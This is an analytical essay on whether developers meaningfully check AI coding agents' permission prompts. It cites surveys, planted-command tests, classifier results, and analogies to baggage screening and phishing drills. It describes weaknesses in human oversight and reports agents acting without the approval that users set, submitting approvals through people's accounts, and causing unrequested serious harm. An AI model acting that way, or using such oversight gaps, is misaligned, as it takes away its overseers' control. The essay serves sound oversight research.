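Inspecting diffs was a partial exception. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to give unexamined approval to four types of action: reading sensitive files, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production or deployment settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It's also possible that people who inspect diffs are more cautious about consequences in general. The researchers compared several review practices with each type of action, and only six of the 76 comparisons were significant after they corrected for the number of tests. One of the six went the other way: developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of sensitive files without close review.

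### Developers who know about the risks

Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents said they were less careful. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none.

The odds of approving without close review were 2.8 times as high among developers who knew of a problem, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The researchers suggest that some of these developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a developer who lost files after a hasty approval would then know of an incident. Some people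 also tick more boxes than others in any survey, which can create a correlation between unrelated answers.

So the result suggests that awareness of incidents is a poor sign of checking, not that warning developers about incidents makes them careless. High stakes also seem to be a poor sign of checking. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unexamined approvals than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

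Volunteers described their own behaviour at one point in time, and the researchers make no claims about causes. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because of the response-time screening, and may have removed some honest answers and kept some fake ones. The 64% could be too low if people are reluctant to admit carelessness. A glance may also be enough for a familiar, harmless command, so the 64% isn't the share of developers who fail to check. The survey didn't cover allow-rules, so two developers with the same habits could give different answers because one sees far fewer prompts.

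### How practitioners say they read prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* examines more directly what people do when a prompt appears. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

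These answers depend heavily on the wording. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents said this without also saying that they read requests carefully. Both figures are self-reported.

About three quarters of respondents say they look more carefully when the agent requests permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the user can recognise a risky request. The command `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` could delete data without containing the word "delete", and it won't seem unexpected if the agent has been running scripts all morning.

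A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The interviews suggest several reasons. One interviewee found it exhausting to read and answer every request, another said there were too many to go through, and someone else often approved without much thought because of a deadline. Some paid less attention because the agent was working in an isolated environment, which may be reasonable.

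The researchers conclude that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, which matters for systems that learn from past decisions. Wang and colleagues cite one such system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and suggest that language models could draft permission policies for users to review. But if people approved past requests out of habit, a system that predicts those approvals accurately has learned the habit rather than what people would want after reading the request.

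### What a prompt lets the user check

Even a user who reads carefully can judge an action only from what the prompt displays and what she already knows. Wang and colleagues compared how agent products presented actions for approval as of April 2026. The last column of the table applies their categories to the script that resets a database.

| What the user sees | Where it appears | What it would reveal about the reset |
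|---|---|---|
| A bare request to allow an action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost nothing |
| The raw command | Claude Code's default prompts | The name of the script |
| A command with an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions | Possibly that the script deletes data |
| A diff | Claude Code's file edits | Nothing, because the reset changes no code |
| An outline of the plan | Devin | That a reset is one step, if the plan includes it |
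| A summary with details to expand | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whatever the details contain |

Wang and colleagues found that diffs and plans, which contain the most information, appear with the less common kinds of approval. Most prompts show a single command on one line, which a technical user may be able to judge but most other people can't.

Technical users can struggle too. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the 31 reports of uninformative prompts involved commands that were either hard to interpret or too short to reveal their effects. In one example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that tests whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the result. The user has to decode all of it to confirm that one word will change. The command `cargo build`, which compiles a program, is short and looks routine,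 but if the program depends on somebody else's malicious code, the build can copy the user's login keys.

The 31 reports show that people approve harmful commands whose effects the prompt didn't reveal. In such cases, reading the prompt for longer wouldn't have helped. The reports don't show how often prompts are uninformative, because the study covers only public reports of agents misusing files, most of them from pages where users report software problems, and nobody knows how many approvals took place without incident.

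Sometimes users can't check an action beforehand because the agent doesn't ask for approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the agent still created an email draft without asking them, and they could only prevent this by blocking the tool entirely. They argue that frequent prompts can create an appearance of control while the product makes some decisions itself.

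Clearer language has limited benefits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Before the day began, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four plainly worded categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

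In this group, about 60% of the unrequested actions (148) went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of them, although the prompts described each action. Some may have clicked without reading, while others may have read the description and been happy with an action they hadn't asked for, especially in a simulation where they had nothing to lose.

People who were instead asked to approve each of the 18 actions blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested ones. They also saw more prompts (18 against an average of 10.9), so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain how many bad actions people let through. But the groups also differed in other ways, including the work of setting rules beforehand, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

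### Earlier evidence from phones and consent dialogues

The idea that showing people a request doesn't ensure they pay attention to it or understand it is much older than AI agents. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that Android phones then showed users before they installed an app, listing what the app would be able to do. They surveyed 308 users online and watched others install an app.

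In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look said they used to. The survey and the observations match closely, which is mildly reassuring about self-reports, but with a sample of only 24, the true share could be anywhere between 5% and 37%.

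Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 3% of respondents got all three right. People who said they had looked at permissions answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the rest. The permission that let an app make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of those asked about it thought it let the app charge their credit card.

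Developers probably understand shell commands better than the general public understood Android's permission labels. An agent's prompt also concerns one action, whereas the Android screen covered everything an app might do. The percentages therefore don't apply to agents, but in both settings a user can read a prompt without understanding it, or ignore one they would have understood.

Research on consent dialogues suggests that people also respond to how a request looks. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed different versions of a dialogue to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many before. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or when the buttons presented the decision as voluntary.

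Button design can also affect what users approve. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested cookie consent dialogues in an experiment with 150 university students. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. A highlighted "Yes" on an approval prompt could plausibly have the same effect, so a higher approval rate might partly reflect the button's design.

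### Four cases behind the same click

Suppose a programmer approves `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`. The log records the same approval in each of the following cases, but the cases call for different remedies.

| What happened before the click | In the example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She read and understood the request | She knows the script and has confirmed that the address points to her laptop | No change to the prompt, but a way to undo the action in case she is wrong |
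| She read it but couldn't tell what it would do | She sees the script's name and assumes that it resets test settings | A prompt that names the database and says that its contents will be deleted |
| She skipped it because she trusts the agent | The agent has run dozens of scripts for her without trouble | Limits that match the agent's record, with prompts for anything outside it |
| She skipped it out of habit | She has clicked "Yes" forty times today | Fewer routine prompts, and a different look for dangerous ones |

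Developers who say they approve without close review may do so from trust or habit, and the 64% figure doesn't separate the two. A developer who carefully reads prompts she can't interpret would not count towards the 64%, and the practitioner survey would count her among the 47.7% who read carefully. Surveys could therefore show more careful reading even if developers can't interpret the prompts.

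When a user can't tell what a command will do, an alternative is to let it run and show her the results before they become permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The test didn't establish whether real users would spot the damage when reviewing the changes. Once an agent has read a password, YoloFS can't undo that, so it still requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files. It also couldn't undo changes to a database on another computer.

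As with code review, an agent can earn trust, so skipping a prompt can be a good decision. Almost a third of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. A narrow allow-rule suits a command the agent has run many times without a problem, but that record is weak evidence that its database commands are safe. In the survey of 203 developers, those who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards.

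When users approve actions out of habit, designers should change the number and appearance of prompts. If people accept whatever resembles a familiar dialogue, a warning about deleting a database shouldn't look like the forty harmless requests before it. Explaining each command in more detail would help little, because programmers who click without reading would ignore the extra text too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents preview what an action will change, but leaves open whether previews would improve people's decisions or only make them more confident.

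## How could a product measure checking directly?

A company can measure the catch rate by planting actions it knows are bad, even if it doesn't know how often the agent's own actions are bad. If it plants the same bad command in the sessions of 200 programmers and 60 refuse it, the catch rate for that command is 30%.

A catch rate can still mislead on its own, because a user who refuses everything catches every planted action. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a paper on airport security, distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a bag contains a threat and what the screener decides. The same four outcomes apply to approval prompts. If 58 of the 200 programmers would also have refused a harmless command at the same point, they are hardly distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones. A good test therefore also measures how often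 people refuse acceptable actions.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic described a test with planted commands in its August 2026 post on auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

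Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance can't explain the low rate.

Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers approved 800 of those and refused the other 137. They also refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
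|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the testers added little protection beyond the classifier, at least for these commands.

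Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use, so late in a session the testers may have been refusing dangerous commands barely more often than users refuse prompts in general. The rate at which testers refused harmless prompts would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

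The decline fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it appeared after a fixed time, for example, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and the late group would contain more people who were careless from the start. The size of that group is also unknown. If it had 100 members, the true rate could be from 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%.

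### What the testers' approvals could mean

A tester who approved the command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. The tester may also have seen the danger and decided it didn't matter, because the project belonged to someone else and the environment existed only for the study. The vendor would have recorded that reasonable judgment as a miss.

This explanation would change the conclusion only if it applied to many of the testers. If half of the 910 approvals came from testers who understood the command and thought it harmless there, the other 455 testers, or 43% of the total, would still have approved a clearly dangerous command without recognising the danger. The vendor could have tested the explanation by asking each tester, right after the click, what the command would do.

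It's hard to say whether users at work would do better or worse than the participants. They have their own files to lose, and they know their projects well enough to notice a strange command. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and most real mistakes are less obvious than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. Experience also matters, and it is unclear how much the participants resemble people who use Claude Code every day, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption.

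Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, which is no reason to dismiss the test but makes the missing details more important. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The post doesn't list the planted commands, and if Anthropic or the vendor drew them from the same categories, the test would favour the classifier.

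I would still put considerable weight on the low catch rate.

Even with these gaps, the test is much better evidence of poor checking than a 97% approval rate, because every tester was given something they should have refused.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Auto mode also did better in the same post's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety pipeline, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

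These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the pipeline flags. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged all 63 in each mode that contained serious unrequested harm. If it also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3% for manual approval (63 of 1,000) and 2.4% for auto mode (63 of 2,625), even though both modes were equally safe. If the pipeline instead flagged more harmless sessions in manual mode, the percentages could hide part of a real difference. To rule out either bias, Anthropic would need to report how many sessions each mode had and how many of them the pipeline flagged.

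The users who kept manual approval may have done riskier work, such as changes to production systems, which gave their agents more opportunity to do serious damage. Some may also have knowingly approved an action at the prompt that they wanted but had never explicitly requested. It is unclear whether the grading model counted such an approval as a request.

The change of default in August allows a better comparison, because auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers for some weeks. Anthropic could grade random samples of all sessions from Enterprise customers and from users whose default changed, before and after the change, and see whether harm fell more in the second group. The samples would be drawn from everyone in each group, whichever mode they used, so individuals' choice of mode wouldn't bias the comparison.

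### False threats in airport baggage

For years, airports have planted false threats in the X-ray images that security officers, called screeners, inspect. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many false threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

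Screeners caught 88% of these images at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), and earlier studies reported rates between 80% and 90%. Finding threats is a screener's main task, whereas a programmer who sees an approval prompt is trying to finish something else, so we can't infer much about how well programmers could do from the comparison with 13.6%.

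Some screeners had learned to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the object badly, so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example. In others, the scene made no sense, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag.

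The researchers conclude that the catch rate for false threats probably overstates the rate for real ones. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more false threats also do better on a certification test.

A planted command can be just as easy to spot. If an agent fixing a discount calculation asks to delete the user's home folder, the user may notice only because the request is absurd. A request to run `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` while the settings point to the team's database would be much more like a real accident, and would test whether the user looks beyond the prompt.

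Planting threats also changes how well people look for them. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports add fake threats partly to counteract this. A coding agent that planted a bad action in every fiftieth prompt would probably make its users more careful, so their catch rate would overstate how well they checked before the test.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the same method. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, the agency may replace images that nearly everyone catches and reassess those that many miss. This keeps the test useful, but the catch rate can then change because the images changed. The records also had gaps. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had switched the test off on some new machines because of software problems.

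The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports. A company that tests its own employees' approvals could have the same problem, especially if the managers who run the test also want a good score.

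### Simulated phishing

Many organisations test their employees with fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. These tests happen during ordinary work, so they resemble a planted approval prompt more closely than baggage screening does.

The result of a simulated phishing test depends heavily on the email. In Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation received simulated phishing emails over eight months. The least convincing emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients, and the most convincing fooled over 30%. One of the researchers, Dameff (2025), makes the same point in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*: "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Similarly, Anthropic's 13.6%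 is the catch rate for one set of commands, and another set could have produced a very different figure. A more informative test would include commands that range from obvious to subtle and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

More than 56% of the employees clicked on at least one link during the study, so a single failure is weak evidence about a person. Dameff argues against punishing people who fail.

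Avoiding the link doesn't prove that someone checked the email, either. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 phishing-test campaigns at a university, in which employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% as suspicious. Where the software tracked whether people opened the email, only 35% did, so many of those who "passed" had never seen the message. Approval prompts avoid this problem because the agent waits for an answer, so the user can't pass a test by ignoring the prompt.

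Hydari and colleagues also found that employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences and for the training page, which only people who click see, the researchers estimate that clicking once raises the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

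The effect is small but unwelcome, since the training page should have made people more careful. One possible explanation is that people who click and suffer no harm become bolder. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how to report suspicious messages or discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits. A programmer who approves a planted command and then learns that it was harmless might also become less careful, so designing the test includes deciding what the product tells the user afterwards.

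Employees can also warn each other about test emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) randomly divided participants into 30 groups to make this less likely, never sent anyone the same email template twice, and tested each person at most ten times in a year. Developers who share a chat channel would warn each other about a strange prompt at least as quickly.

Tests can also damage trust. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) mentions lower productivity and less trust among employees as hidden drawbacks of simulated phishing. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a guide for organisations, warns that people who don't know about the tests feel under surveillance, and recommends explaining their purpose openly. A company can tell its developers that it plants commands without saying when it does so.

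### Planting actions in everyday work

In a real project, the product would have to block the planted command even if the user approves it. It would then have to tell the user about the test and show the agent's original request, so that a refusal doesn't hold up the work. It should also plant some harmless commands that look equally unusual, to measure how often users refuse commands just because they are unfamiliar.

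Such a test can measure a group much more precisely than an individual. Suppose each of 100 developers sees ten planted commands in a year. A developer who catches seven has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. If the group catches 700 of 1,000, the interval extends only a few percentage points on either side of 70%, or somewhat more if developers differ a lot. Reporting only the group's result would therefore protect employees' privacy without losing much useful information.

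### Measures that don't require planted actions

Other measures are less intrusive, but each identifies only part of what a catch rate would show.

| Measure | What it could identify | Cost to privacy and attention | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a diff or script before approving | Whether the user looked beyond the prompt | Little attention, but a record of which files each person opens | Open the file and close it unread |
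| A short question about the approved action | Whether the user knows what it does | Another interruption, and a record of what each person understands | Guess, or ask an agent |
| A second review of randomly chosen approvals | How many bad actions users approved | A reviewer's time, and access to commands that may contain passwords | Pick a lenient reviewer |
| Refusals split by risk level | Whether users refuse risky actions more often than routine ones | No extra attention, but the log must include the commands | Refuse whatever looks risky |
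| Randomly varied prompt frequency | Whether more prompts cause worse checking | More interruptions for some users, and fewer chances to step in for others | Remove prompts that users would have approved anyway, to change the approval rate |
| Separate identities for people and agents | Whether a person's account gave the approval | Little attention, but a clearer record of each person's decisions | Let an agent use a personal login |

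Opening a script is useful evidence of checking only if users do it by choice. If the product required users to open the script before answering "Yes", everyone who approved would have opened it, and the record would no longer distinguish careful users from careless ones. Users who choose to open a script still may not read it. In the study by Ho and colleagues, over half of the visits to training pages ended within ten seconds.

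A short question comes closer to measuring understanding. After a user approves `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`, but before it runs, the product could ask what the script will change and offer four answers. Users who guess at random will be right a quarter of the time, so if 55% answer correctly and everyone who doesn't know guesses, the share who know is (55% − 25%) ÷ 75%, or 40%. Some users may know the answer from earlier work without having read the prompt, but they would still be able to judge the action. Frequent questions would probably make people read more carefully, so the product should ask them rarely and at random.

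Reviewers can estimate the catch rate for real bad actions by judging a second time the actions users approved or refused. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 prompts and refuse 300, and reviewers judge 100 of the refused actions to be bad. Reviewers also examine a random sample of 300 approved actions and find six bad ones, or 2%. That suggests about 194 bad actions among all 9,700 approvals, so users caught about 100 of 294, or 34%. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 53%. If only one approved action in 1,000 were bad, a sample of 300 would probably contain none. In that case, reviewers could examine a larger share of the risky actions and adjust the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

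Yu and colleagues suggest that teams send long runs of approvals for a second inspection. This may find some careless reviewers, but it can't give a catch rate because it leaves out everyone with shorter runs. It also flags people whose agents rarely make mistakes. They also suggest showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside later defects, which is better because it connects approvals to code quality.

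Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts leaves open whether seeing more prompts lowers the catch rate. A company could test this by randomly assigning some users to see ten routine prompts before a planted command and others to see 50, with the classifier reviewing any actions that no longer produce a prompt. Because the assignment is random, a lower catch rate in the second group would show that the extra prompts caused it. About 100 users per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, while detecting a fall from 17% to 14% would take about 2,300 per group.

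A more basic problem is that agents can submit approvals through people's accounts, which separate identities address. Manji points out that giving agents their own GitHub accounts isn't enough, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The project also needs a rule that counts only approvals from a list of people. Manji adds that if the agent can write the note of who made the decision, the note isn't independent evidence, and recommends that teams define what an approval means.

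### A proposal for banks

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, proposes using several of these measures to decide how much autonomy an agent really has. It describes a standard record of what an agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits.

The draft sorts agents into five tiers. At tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. One example is an agent that fills in loan applications but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

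For an agent to qualify for T2, the bank has to show that human approvals are substantive as well as required by the software. If the logs consistently show people accepting proposals by reflex, the draft classifies the agent as T3, whatever its settings.

The proposed evidence includes how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the prompt shows what an action will affect and what its consequences will be, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Banks would also run "habituation testing", occasionally inserting materially wrong but harmless proposals and blocking them before they take effect. For the loan agent, this could be an application with an income figure that doesn't match the applicant's payslip.

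An incorrect proposal that looks routine would test checking better than a clearly dangerous command, because the employee can't catch the error at a glance and has to compare the proposal with the documents. The bank also knows the correct answer, so there is less room for dispute about whether the employee should have refused.

Approval times, edits and rejections are much weaker evidence, because even careful employees will approve nearly everything if the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the classification depended on these signals, a bank that wants to keep its T2 status would have a reason to encourage pointless edits, or employees could wait 30 seconds before clicking. Hsu and colleagues recognise that banks have an incentive to seek a favourable classification, and want pilot projects to test whether their safeguards are sufficient. It would be safer to use these signals to decide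 where to run planted tests and second reviews, and base the classification on the results.

Under the draft, a bank can reach the second of three levels of assurance by testing its own agent, but the third requires a qualified independent assessor. The TSA's experience with local testers is a good reason to prefer the third level when a claim of human control is important.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring employees this way calls for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also leave two questions for future research: which patterns in approval logs show careful review, and whether complacency tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. A bank could start on the second question by comparing each team's catch rate for planted errors with the share of real errors that later audits show the team approved.
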